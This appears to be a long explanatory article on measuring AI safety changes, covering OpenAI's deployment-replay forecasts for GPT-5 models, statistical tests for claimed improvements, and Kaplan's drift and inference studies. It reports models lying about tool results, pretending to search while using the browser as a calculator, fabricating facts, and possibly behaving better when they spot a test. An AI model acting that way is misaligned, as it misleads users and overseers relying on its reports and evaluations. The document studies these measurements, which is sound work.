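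MLCommons plans to send responses to human reviewers when its automatic grader has low confidence, and to track how much of the benchmark people have reviewed. That should improve the labels on borderline cases, but only a random sample will catch the mistakes the grader makes with high confidence. Reviewers also should not see the grader's label or the model's name. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed the automatic verdict on its labeling form, which tends to make reviewers agree with it and makes the grader look more accurate than it is.

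## Replaying real conversations with a new model

In deployment replay, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation, a new model writes the next response in real past conversations. Every model can be given the same prompts, which makes the comparison fair, and those prompts represent real traffic, so the results can be used to estimate what users will see. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested the method on four releases of the models behind ChatGPT.

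### From old conversations to a forecast

OpenAI starts with recent conversations between users and the earlier model, and automatically removes identifying information. It picks user messages uniformly at random and cuts off each conversation right after the chosen message. The part that remains, here called an opening, often contains several messages, including some of the earlier model's replies. The new model then writes the next response in an environment built to resemble the real product.

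OpenAI runs an automated audit of these responses to find kinds of misbehaviour not yet on its list. It adds any new kinds to the list, finalizes the grading instructions for every category, and has a language model grade the responses. The share labelled harmful is the forecast for the new model. After release, OpenAI applies the same grader to a sample of the new model's real traffic and checks the forecast against the result.

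Let r(A → B) be the harmful-output rate when model A answers openings from model B's traffic, and r(A) the rate in A's own real traffic. GPT-5.4 followed GPT-5.2, so the forecast for r(5.4) is r(5.4 → 5.2). Replaying GPT-5.2 on the same openings to measure r(5.2 → 5.2) would be a bridge run on a representative sample, and would allow a paired comparison of the two models. Outsiders can't make that comparison because Williams and colleagues publish only aggregate rates and statistical comparisons.

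### The test on GPT-5 models

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All four are "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer. The sample covers only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excludes temporary chats, Enterprise accounts and conversations with attached files, among others. The rates may therefore not hold for all ChatGPT conversations.

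The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, labeled responses in 20 categories. Eleven cover disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine cover other unwanted behavior, such as lying about a tool's results.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release, then improved the replay software and registered new ones on 20 April. The outcomes came from traffic between 12 and 26 March, and nobody on the team looked at them until 21 April. The team therefore made the revised forecasts without knowing the results, but too late to inform the decision to release the model.

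OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gave early forecasts for eleven content categories. Ten of the forecasts were lower than the rates later measured in real traffic. OpenAI had expected the forecasts to be too high, because the replay tested the model without the product's other safeguards.

### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is limited evidence of accuracy because some categories are hundreds of times more common than others, so any method that can tell common failures from rare ones will get a high correlation.

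The table gives some of the revised forecasts for GPT-5.4, in harmful outputs per 100,000 responses.

| Category | GPT-5.2, real traffic | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

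The replay did best on lying about tools, where it predicted that the rate would triple. It did worst on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The replay predicted a sharp fall, but the rate more than tripled, to 21 times the predicted value. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

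They also tested whether replay at least predicts the direction of a change, comparing it with Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's test set of real prompts on which earlier models had failed. Selecting prompts this way makes regression to the mean likely. In the nine content categories with results from both methods, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases across three releases. Replay got the direction right in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in 7.

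Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were on extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the set predicted no change each time, which counted as wrong. Without extremism, replay scores 9 of 10 and Challenging Prompts scores 7 of 10.

The other 14 changes were smaller than a factor of 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 8 of these and Challenging Prompts in 9, so neither did much better than chance. Some changes were too small to have a reliable direction. For example, the rate of violent content went from 11.3 to 11.4 per 100,000 between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

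### Old scores under a new grader

Williams and colleagues had to recompute GPT-5's scores on Challenging Prompts to compare it with later models, because OpenAI's graders had changed since GPT-5's release. The failure rates for some categories changed a lot. OpenAI's November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1 reported that GPT-5 failed on 4.7% of the prompts about sexual content involving minors, but the recomputed rate is 0.9%. For violent content, the rate rose from 5.4% to 9.1%. OpenAI may also have changed some prompts, so the new graders may not explain the whole difference.

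The recomputed scores also change the comparison between models. In the November figures, the failure rate on the prompts about minors roughly doubles, from 4.7% for GPT-5 to 9.9% for GPT-5.1. In the later figures, it rises almost tenfold, from 0.9% to 8.7%. GPT-5.1 does worse in both, but a reader who took one model's score from each table would calculate a different increase.

### Assuming that nothing changes

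A simpler forecast is that the new model will have the same rates as the last one. For GPT-5.4, replay came closer than this in 11 of the 20 categories, but it was no better overall. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast p against the K harmful outputs found in N responses using

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better. Averaged over all categories, replay's score was slightly worse than the other method's, and the test for an advantage gave a p-value of 0.66.

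This is weak evidence against replay too, because the common failures dominate the average. Replay did much worse on fabricated facts and better by almost the same amount on lying about tools. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference, and the differences in the other 17 categories nearly cancel out. A test that depends so much on three categories has little power to detect an advantage.

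Replay predicted the new model's rate better than the previous model's rate did in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least 1.5×, but in only 3 of the other 9. OpenAI emphasises the first group because large changes matter most for a release. But looking only at that group favours replay. If a rate doubles, a forecast of no change is wrong by a factor of two, so the categories that changed most are also the ones where that forecast did badly. Nobody knows before release which categories will change most.

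Two data corrections raised the p-values. The test against last release's rates gave a p-value of 0.20 with the April forecasts. This rose to 0.66 when the team corrected GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts, which it had entered as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting a separate error in the baseline from Challenging Prompts raised the p-value for that comparison from 0.006 to 0.047. Williams and colleagues don't treat the second result as confirmatory, because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

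### Changed conversations or an imperfect replay

A forecast can be wrong because users of the new model have different conversations, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer openings from its own traffic after release. The error then splits into two factors:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4)
= [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

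In the first bracket, the model and replay environment are the same and only the openings differ. In the second, the model and the source of the openings are the same, so the difference comes mainly from the environment. This second bracket is a null comparison, and a perfect replay would give a ratio close to 1.

The two errors can partly cancel. Suppose the forecast is 10 per 100,000, the replay on the new model's own openings gives 20, and the real rate is 16. The change in openings halves the rate and the environment inflates it by a quarter, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 1.6 instead of 2.

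For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5×. So the rate of calculator hacking in replays of GPT-5.4's own conversations can't have been much above 4 per 100,000, compared with 35.2 in real use. Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was that they generated the replies with different software from that used for real traffic, and they have since corrected this.

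Tool use is harder to replay, because a web page or a file may have changed since the original conversation. An unreleased model with access to live systems could also do real damage during the test. For coding work, Williams and colleagues had a second language model imitate the tools. They gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool results and read-only access to network services. They tested this method on about 120,000 sessions by OpenAI employees.

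A judge model was then shown a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation lacked the extra information, and 49.5% of the time when the simulation had all of it, almost the 50% expected from guessing. A realistic-looking session could still produce the wrong rate of misbehaviour, so the null comparison is the more useful check. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions, its misbehaviour rates matched the real ones "just about, within error bars".

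Replay also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or evaluation. It classified 5.4% of the real conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.1% of the replayed ones and at least 98.9% of those from conventional test sets. If a new model is better than the old one at spotting tests and behaves better when it spots one, its rate of harmful outputs will fall more on a conventional set than in real use.

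### GPT-5.2 on two sets of conversations

The finding that changed conversations cause only modest errors comes from GPT-5.4 alone, and the same paper's rates for GPT-5.2 suggest that the errors can be larger. Williams and colleagues list two replay rates for each release, one for the earlier model and one for the new model. The second rate for GPT-5.4 matches the forecast that they describe elsewhere as GPT-5.4 answering openings from GPT-5.2's traffic. The second rate for GPT-5.2 must therefore come from GPT-5.2 answering openings from GPT-5.1's traffic.

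They don't explicitly label the first figure in each pair. It differs from the real rate, so it must come from a replay. They did replay GPT-5.2 on its own openings, and the comparison with GPT-5.4 makes sense only if both models answered the same ones. On that reading, these are the rates of disallowed sexual content per 100,000 responses:

| | Openings from GPT-5.1's traffic | Openings from GPT-5.2's traffic |
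|---|---|---|
| Replay of GPT-5.1 | 56.2 | – |
| Replay of GPT-5.2 | 37.8 | 100.3 |
| Replay of GPT-5.4 | – | 92.1 |
| Real traffic | 53.0 (GPT-5.1) | 88.7 (GPT-5.2) |

When replayed on the openings of GPT-5.1's conversations, GPT-5.2 produced a third less disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.1. But in real traffic, the rate rose by two thirds when GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5.1. Of the 13 large changes in the content categories, this is the only one for which the replay predicted the wrong direction.

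The same model's rate is 2.7 times as high on its own openings as on its predecessor's. If each replay covered about 200,000 openings, the rates correspond to roughly 200 and 76 harmful outputs, so chance can't explain the gap. The gaps are even larger for self-harm and violent wrongdoing.

One possible explanation is that users asked for different things, since the GPT-5.1 openings date from 12 November to 9 December 2025 and the GPT-5.2 openings from 11 December to the end of January. Another is that the openings include the model's earlier replies. If GPT-5.2 was more willing to begin an explicit story, more of its users would have gone on to ask for the next part. The GPT-5.1 openings can't show this, because GPT-5.2 didn't write the replies in them.

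The replay software may also have changed between the two runs. For GPT-5.4, the forecast rate of sexual content was about 47 per 100,000 in the March system card and 92.1 after the April revision, although both forecasts used conversations from GPT-5.2's traffic. A change that large could explain much of the gap for GPT-5.2. However, at least the run that replayed GPT-5.2 on its own openings was close to the real rate, with 100.3 per 100,000 in the replay and 88.7 in real traffic.

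A replay of the earlier model is also the right baseline for a new model. Using the earlier model's real replies, which OpenAI already has, would save computation but distort the comparison. GPT-5.2 produced harassment in 56.0 of every 100,000 real responses and 37.6 of every 100,000 replayed ones. GPT-5.4's replayed rate was 36.5, which is 35% below GPT-5.2's real rate but only 3% below its replayed rate, so most of the 35% difference comes from comparing real traffic with a replay.

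### Variation while the model stays the same

Rates in real traffic also change between releases. Williams and colleagues compared how much weekly rates varied within each deployment with how much they changed from one model to the next, leaving out weeks with unusually small samples. In the median category, the rate varied more during a single model's deployment than it changed between adjacent models, but in the categories with the most variation, the largest changes came with a new model.

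OpenAI also updates system prompts and makes other adjustments while a model is in use, so the same model may have behaved differently from week to week. Williams and colleagues warn that these changes confound the comparison. Weekly counts also vary by chance. If GPT-5.1's 200,000 conversations were spread evenly over four weeks, a category with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would yield about five harmful outputs a week, and the highest weekly count could easily be double the lowest.

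The rate of harmful outputs can differ just before and just after a release for reasons unrelated to the new model. Replaying the same conversation openings with both models removes this problem from the comparison between them. The forecast may still be poor, because the openings may already be out of date. Williams and colleagues drew their openings from most of each model's time in use, and now think the most recent conversations might have been a better choice.

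### A replay that outsiders can run

Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for recent private data. Tests with WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would have the higher rate 63.9% of the time, significantly better than chance.

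In their companion analysis of five models, Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of forecasts based on WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. When they ranked the models within each category by WildChat rate and by real rate, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.57. WildChat rates can therefore roughly indicate which model is worse, but they predict the exact rate in use poorly.

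Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either, and graders use that reasoning to judge whether the model lied or knowingly made something up. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error on such categories from 2.5× to 3.1×, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

WildChat's main advantage is that anyone can give the same conversation openings to models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 15 models from four developers, using GPT-5.4 to judge whether each response showed any misaligned behaviour. They acknowledge that this judge may have favoured OpenAI's models. A second judge, o3, ranked the models almost identically, but it is also an OpenAI model and could share any such bias. Like any fixed public set, WildChat will become less useful over time, and most of its conversations are short.

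### Harms too rare for a replay

OpenAI puts the detection limit of its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. With 200,000 conversation openings, a behaviour at that rate would appear once on average, but would have a 37% chance of not appearing at all. By the rule of three, a behaviour would have to occur in about 1 in 67,000 responses to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

Comparing models takes far more data. By the earlier formula, detecting that a rate has halved takes about 47 harmful outputs from the earlier model if the samples are independent. In 200,000 responses, that means a rate of at least 23.5 per 100,000. Only three of the nine content categories with results from both methods were that common in GPT-5.2's real traffic. Pairing the responses would reduce the number of harmful outputs needed.

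Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit for new kinds of misbehaviour would find any behaviour that appeared at least ten times in the sample. In GPT-5.4's 700,000 real conversations, a behaviour with a rate of 1 in 35,000 would appear about 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The audit found nothing new, which is evidence against new misbehaviour at or above that rate if the assumption is correct. The assumption has little support, however. A retrospective analysis found that auditing replayed conversations would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that is only one behaviour, and it is fairly common.

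Replaying more conversations lowers these limits only in proportion to the number replayed. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky openings and correcting the estimate with weights, but they note that this may not help if the danger comes from a new ability that no old conversation would prompt the model to use.

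## When a small fall in the rate shows that a model has improved

A developer that calls a new model safer because its harmful-output rate fell could be making any of four claims:

1. The measured rate fell.
2. The new model is safer than the earlier one on the prompts in the test.
3. The new model is safer across the target population.
4. Fewer people come to harm.

Subtracting one measured rate from the other is enough to show that the measured rate fell. Showing that the new model is safer on the test prompts also requires that both models answered those prompts, that the grader was about equally accurate on both, and that the fall is too large to come from randomness in individual responses. Showing that it is safer on the target population of prompts further requires a random sample of that population or suitable weights, and a margin of error that accounts for the choice of prompts.

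A claim that fewer people are harmed needs evidence from outside the test. A harmful response does damage only if it gets past the product's other safeguards and somebody believes it or acts on it. OpenAI's replay rates for GPT-5.4 don't account for those safeguards. The number of people harmed also depends on how much people use the model. If the rate falls from 10 to 8 per 100,000 while traffic doubles from one billion responses to two billion, the number of harmful responses rises from 100,000 to 160,000.

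A model can do better in tests than earlier models even as the rate of harmful responses in real use rises. OpenAI tests its models in simulated long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and reports that GPT-5.4 outperformed earlier models "across all dynamic mental health evaluations". But Williams and colleagues found that responses encouraging an unhealthy dependence on the model rose from 12.6 per 100,000 in GPT-5.2's real traffic to 32.1 in GPT-5.4's. Both results can be correct, because the simulated users were adversarial and most real users aren't. Real users may also have changed what they asked.

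### Absolute and relative change

If harmful outputs fall from 10 to 8 per 100,000 responses, the rate drops by 0.002 percentage points, or 20%, which means 20,000 fewer harmful responses in a billion. These figures describe the same change, but 0.002 percentage points sounds trivial and 20,000 responses sounds large. A reader needs the starting rate as well as the relative change, since a 20% fall from 10% to 8% would mean 20 million fewer harmful responses in a billion.

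Whether a fall in the rate is evidence of improvement depends on the number of harmful outputs as well as the size of the fall. If the rate falls from 10 to 8 per 100,000 and each model gave 200,000 responses, the count falls from 20 harmful outputs to 16, and the p-value is about 0.6. With ten million responses each, the count falls from 1,000 to 800, and the p-value is below 0.00001. A much larger relative fall can also be noise when the counts are small. If one model gives 5 harmful outputs and the next gives 1 on the same number of prompts, the rate has fallen by 80%, but the p-value is 0.22.

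The rate also counts every harmful response equally. Suppose that minor failures fall from 9 to 6 per 100,000 while dangerous ones rise from 1 to 2, so the total falls from 10 to 8. If one dangerous response does as much damage as ten minor ones, the weighted total rises from 19 to 26. Failures can also become less severe without any change in the rate. OpenAI reports in its GPT-5 system card that a training method called "safe-completions" made the remaining failures less severe. The method focuses on whether the output is safe instead of sorting requests into allowed and forbidden.

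An increase in refusals can also offset a fall in the harmful-output rate. A model that refuses every request has a harmful-output rate of zero. If a new model gives 2 fewer harmful responses per 100,000 requests but refuses 200 more harmless ones, it refuses 100 more harmless requests for each harmful response it avoids. That might be worthwhile for questions about nerve agents but not for questions about overdose symptoms. This trade-off isn't inevitable, since OpenAI found that safe-completions also made its models more helpful. But readers can judge the trade-off only if the developer publishes both the harmful-output rate and the rate at which the model refuses harmless requests.

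The rate of one harm may fall while the rates of others rise. In real traffic, GPT-5.4 had a lower rate than GPT-5.2 in 3 of the 11 categories of disallowed content and a higher rate in the other 8. A developer could truthfully report any of the three falls and still mislead readers about the model.

### Six checks

Before treating a fall as an improvement, an evaluator can go through these checks in order:

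1. The evaluator fixed the claim, and the smallest change worth acting on, before seeing the results.
2. The confidence interval for the change excludes zero.
3. The result survives a correction for the number of categories tested.
4. Both models answered the same prompts, or the evaluator can justify a correction for the different mix.
5. The same grader labeled both models' responses, and people checked its accuracy on each.
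6. The fall is larger than the differences that appear when the model hasn't changed.

The evaluator fixes the claim first because a large evaluation produces many rates. With 20 categories, two reasoning modes and six languages, a developer has 240 to choose from, and some will have fallen by chance. The evaluator also fixes the smallest relevant change, because very large samples make trivial falls statistically significant. If the evaluator has decided that a fall of less than 10% isn't worth claiming, an interval from 2% to 25% shows that the rate fell, but not that it fell by at least 10%.

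### Testing many categories

If a developer tests 20 independent categories at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one significant difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The chance of at least one significant fall, which the developer might announce as an improvement, is about 40%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of 20 categories needs a p-value below 0.05/20, or 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less, but each test then needs about 90% more prompts to keep 80% power.

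The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest one that is no greater than its rank times 0.0025. It accepts that result and every result with a smaller p-value. If the tests are independent, at most 5% of the accepted findings are false on average. This procedure suits a table of many changes, but Bonferroni is better when the developer picks one improvement from the table to announce. Neither correction is needed if the developer named one category in advance and tests only that one.

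Another remedy is to test the chosen category again on new prompts. Kaplan did this in a study of disposition drift, which fine-tuned small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, to see whether their behaviour changed on unrelated questions. In a preliminary run covering seven traits, the overall score for the model trained only on harmful advice fell by 2.6 points, well within the noise, but its score for declining unneeded power and resources fell by about 18 points. Kaplan wrote new questions for that trait and measured a fall of 12 points. The effect was real, but the first estimate was probably too high because of regression to the mean.

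### Comparing a model with itself

A null comparison has the same model on both sides, so any difference comes from noise or from a fault in the method. Kaplan had 40 versions and configurations of his models answer every question twice. On the questions about power and resources, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points. Of the 40 comparisons for each type of question, the 95% intervals excluded zero in 2 for power and resources, 1 for accepting human oversight, and none for harmful requests. Chance alone should produce about 2 in each group, so his intervals were wide enough for this kind of noise.

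When Kaplan ran the unmodified model on different rented servers, its scores varied by up to about 3 points. Comparing two sets of answers from one server can't detect that variation, because a null comparison includes only the sources of variation that differ between its two sides. An evaluator who compares models tested in different months, on different servers and with different prompts therefore needs a null comparison whose two sides differ in the same ways.

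Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, used two kinds of null comparison to separate noise from software faults. A language model graded responses on a seven-point scale. Two ordinary runs of one model on 220 prompts differed by 0.05 points, with an interval from −0.18 to +0.08. In the other kind, the model produced its responses through speculative decoding, in which a model that uses less compute drafts the text and the full model accepts or replaces each word. The acceptance rule provably leaves the full model's output probabilities unchanged, apart from rounding, so a real difference would point to a fault in the software. This comparison exposed two such faults during development.

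In the final experiments, the speculative version differed from the ordinary one by +0.05 points for one model and −0.14 for another. The interval for the second difference, −0.27 to −0.01, narrowly excluded zero. One such result among several null comparisons could easily be due to chance, but it could also be due to a small remaining fault.

A developer can collect null comparisons with little extra work by rerunning the earlier model on each new evaluation. If there has been no real change, the chance that the new model's fall is larger than all of 20 comparable null differences is 1 in 21, or about 5%. Reaching the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025 this way would take 399 null comparisons, so the evaluator still has to rely on calculated intervals for many categories.

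Kaplan's questions also concern behaviour that is far more common than harmful outputs are in ordinary traffic. He calculates that distinguishing a 0.4% rate from a 0.9% rate takes about 4,000 independent replies per model, which agrees with the sample-size formula for two rare rates. In his data, the similarity between rewordings of one question multiplied the variance by up to three, which could raise the number of replies needed to about 12,000 per model.

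### Showing that safety was kept

A finding of "no significant difference" doesn't show that an update did no damage, though developers often want to claim this. If the earlier model gives 10 harmful outputs in 100,000 responses and the new one gives 17, the measured rate has risen by 70%, but the p-value is 0.25, so the rise is not statistically significant. Smaller tests are less likely to find a significant rise, so relying on this standard would give developers a reason to test less.

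System cards often use this wording. OpenAI describes GPT-5.4 as "generally on par" with its predecessors on image prompts and adds that minor regressions on erotic content had low statistical significance. A confidence interval would be more informative because it would show how large a regression the test could have missed.

In a non-inferiority test, the evaluator decides in advance on the largest acceptable rise in the rate, such as 20%, and the model passes only if the data rule out a larger one. With a 20% limit, the upper end of the 90% interval for the ratio of the new rate to the old one must be below 1.2. A 90% interval leaves 5% on each side, which matches a one-sided test at the 5% level. An equivalence test sets both an upper and a lower limit, and the whole 90% interval must lie between them.

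These tests need large samples when harm is rare. If both models give 10 harmful outputs in samples of equal size, the 90% interval for the ratio of their rates runs from 0.48 to 2.09. The new model fails the non-inferiority test because its true rate could be twice as high. For an 80% chance of passing when the true rates are equal, the evaluator needs about 370 harmful outputs from each model. At a rate of 10 per 100,000, that takes about 3.7 million responses per model.

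In his study of inference optimizations, Kaplan set an equivalence bound of ±0.3 points on the seven-point scale before running the experiment. A version of the model compressed to 4-bit precision passed the equivalence test. The null comparison gave −0.14, which is significantly different from zero, but its confidence interval lies entirely inside ±0.3, so it also passes. Both results are possible because the significance test checks for any difference, while the equivalence test checks whether there could be one large enough to matter.

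The bounds in the drift study carry less weight. Kaplan treated ±5 percentage points as "no effect" when planning the experiments, but he states that he did not fix that bound, or the ±0.3 he borrowed from the earlier study, before taking the measurements. He therefore reports the narrowest bound that each result would satisfy and lets readers decide whether it is narrow enough.

One of those results shows that an equivalence finding may hold only for the setting tested. A model trained on advice that was three-quarters harmful stayed within ±3 points of one trained only on correct advice, as long as it reasoned before answering. That bound leaves out differences between servers, which could be just as large. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the same model gave the aligned answer 30 points less often. This matters because operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money.

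Small permitted rises can also add up. If each of five releases has a rate 20% higher than the one before, each could pass a non-inferiority test that allows a rise of slightly more than 20%, but the fifth will have about 2.5 times the original rate. Comparing every release with the same older model, with both run on the current prompts, would reveal the total rise.

### Two falls from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4

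Two of the three falls in disallowed content illustrate how the checks apply to published figures. Unsafe assistance with self-harm fell from 5.0 to 3.7 per 100,000 responses in real traffic, and help with violent wrongdoing fell from 24.9 to 15.9.

Williams and colleagues preregistered tests of how well replay predicts such rates. They did not claim in advance that either category would improve, and they did not set the smallest improvement that would matter. A claim that either category improved therefore fails the first check, and anyone who singles out these results has to correct for the other categories they could have picked.

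The next two checks depend on the number of cases. Williams and colleagues give rates per response but not case counts, and they describe their samples as about 200,000 conversations for GPT-5.2 and 700,000 for GPT-5.4. If each conversation contributed one response, the self-harm rates are based on about 10 cases for GPT-5.2 and 26 for GPT-5.4, and the violent wrongdoing rates on about 50 and 111.

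The GPT-5.2 counts are probably too low. The paper gives that model's rates both as measured and after adding half a case to each count. With 200,000 responses, half a case would add 0.25 per 100,000 to every rate. But no rate changes by more than 0.1 and several don't change at all, which implies more than 500,000 responses. The table shows the results for both sample sizes, with 700,000 responses for GPT-5.4 in both cases.

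| | Self-harm | Violent wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|
| Real traffic, per 100,000 | 5.0 to 3.7 | 24.9 to 15.9 |
| Relative change | −26% | −36% |
| Cases, with 200,000 GPT-5.2 responses | 10 and 26 | 50 and 111 |
| 95% interval for the relative change | −64% to +54% | −54% to −11% |
| p-value | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| Cases, with 500,000 GPT-5.2 responses | 25 and 26 | 125 and 111 |
| p-value | 0.3 | 0.0005 |
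| Replay on shared openings, per 100,000 | 6.2 to 5.5 | 26.2 to 15.9 |

The measured fall in the self-harm rate is compatible with no real change at either sample size. It is also compatible with a real fall of more than half, so the data don't show that the model stayed the same.

The interval for violent wrongdoing excludes zero. With the smaller sample, the p-value is 0.007 by the usual normal approximation and 0.010 by the exact conditional test. Neither is below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025 for 20 categories. The result still passes the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, because at least seven other categories changed far more clearly, most of them for the worse.

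With 500,000 responses, the result for violent wrongdoing is also significant after Bonferroni correction, but only if the responses are independent. If they came from 200,000 conversations, and every response in a harmful conversation was harmful, the 125 harmful responses would count as only 50 independent cases. The strength of the evidence therefore lies somewhere between the two p-values, but the published figures aren't enough to determine where.

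Real users did not put the same prompts to both models, so the traffic figures alone fail the fourth check. Replay does compare the models on the same prompts, assuming that the first figure in each pair is GPT-5.2 answering openings from its own traffic. The replayed rate of violent wrongdoing fell by 39%, close to the 36% in real use. If each replay covered 200,000 openings, an unpaired test gives a p-value of about 0.03. This is useful support, but at the previous release replay predicted that violent wrongdoing would fall by more than half, and the real rate rose by a quarter.

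The same grader labeled both models' traffic, but a specificity 0.009 percentage points higher on GPT-5.4's responses could produce the whole fall in the rate of violent wrongdoing. Ruling this out would require an audit of flagged responses from each model.

The last check compares GPT-5.2's replayed rates with its rates in real traffic. Although the model is the same, the rates differ by 1.2 per 100,000 for self-harm and 1.3 for violent wrongdoing. The fall in self-harm between the two models was 1.3, about the same as the same-model difference, while the fall in violent wrongdoing was 9.0, about seven times the same-model difference. A stricter same-model comparison would compare some weeks of GPT-5.2's traffic with others, since rates often varied a good deal while one model was in use. The size of the fall also depends on the baseline. The rate of violent wrongdoing was 19.7 under GPT-5.1,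 and GPT-5.4's rate is 19% lower than that.

GPT-5.4 was therefore probably less likely than GPT-5.2 to help with violent wrongdoing in ordinary use, but the traffic data don't show whether it improved on self-harm. On OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, by contrast, OpenAI reports that the failure rate on self-harm fell from 4.7% to 1.3%, which it calls statistically significant, while the share of acceptable responses on violent wrongdoing fell from 97.9% to 97.1%. The self-harm result supports a claim about those prompts, which earlier models had failed, but not about the target population.

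### How strict the threshold should be

One reason for strict thresholds is that developers want to find improvements, choose which ones to publish, and usually hold the only data that could contradict them. Weak tests make the published improvements even less reliable. With 200,000 responses per model, a real fall from 10 to 8 per 100,000 reaches significance only about 10% of the time. Suppose that one update in five brings such a fall and the rest change nothing. Then 2% of updates will show a significant fall that is real, and another 2% will show one that is due to chance, so half of the announced improvements will be false.

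At a stricter threshold of 0.0025, the same test detects only about 1% of the real falls, and roughly a third of the announced improvements are still false. Keeping the ordinary 5% threshold but collecting enough data for 80% power lowers the false share to about 11%.

Strict thresholds can cause harm by delaying the switch to a safer model. If the new model lowers the rate from 10 to 8 per 100,000, each month of delay on a service with a billion responses a month results in 20,000 more harmful responses. A rule that keeps the earlier model until the new one passes a strict test gives no weight to this harm. If wrongly switching would be as bad as wrongly keeping the earlier model, and nothing else separates the two, it is better to choose the model with the lower measured rate, even if the difference is far from significant.

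That argument concerns which model to run, and it doesn't justify a public claim that the model is safer. It also fails when the errors aren't equally bad, as when a new model may have abilities that no existing test covers, or the worst plausible rise may be in a harm that nobody can undo. In those cases, a developer can require the new model to be non-inferior on the most serious categories of harm and release it to a random 5% of users first. If the new rate turned out to be 12 per 100,000 instead of 10, the trial would cause about 1,000 extra harmful responses a month, compared with 20,000 under a full release. It would also provide tens of millions of responses from which to draw a better sample.

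Alarms need a looser threshold than claims of improvement. Disallowed sexual content involving minors rose from 7.2 to 12.3 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, an increase of 71%. The p-value is between about 0.05 and 0.01, depending on the size of GPT-5.2's sample, so this rise also does not meet the Bonferroni threshold. A developer that applied the threshold to both changes would reasonably not announce an improvement on violent wrongdoing, but it would also not investigate this rise. OpenAI says that it uses its replay estimates mainly to look for regressions. A false alarm takes some staff time, while a missed regression leaves users exposed to the problem.
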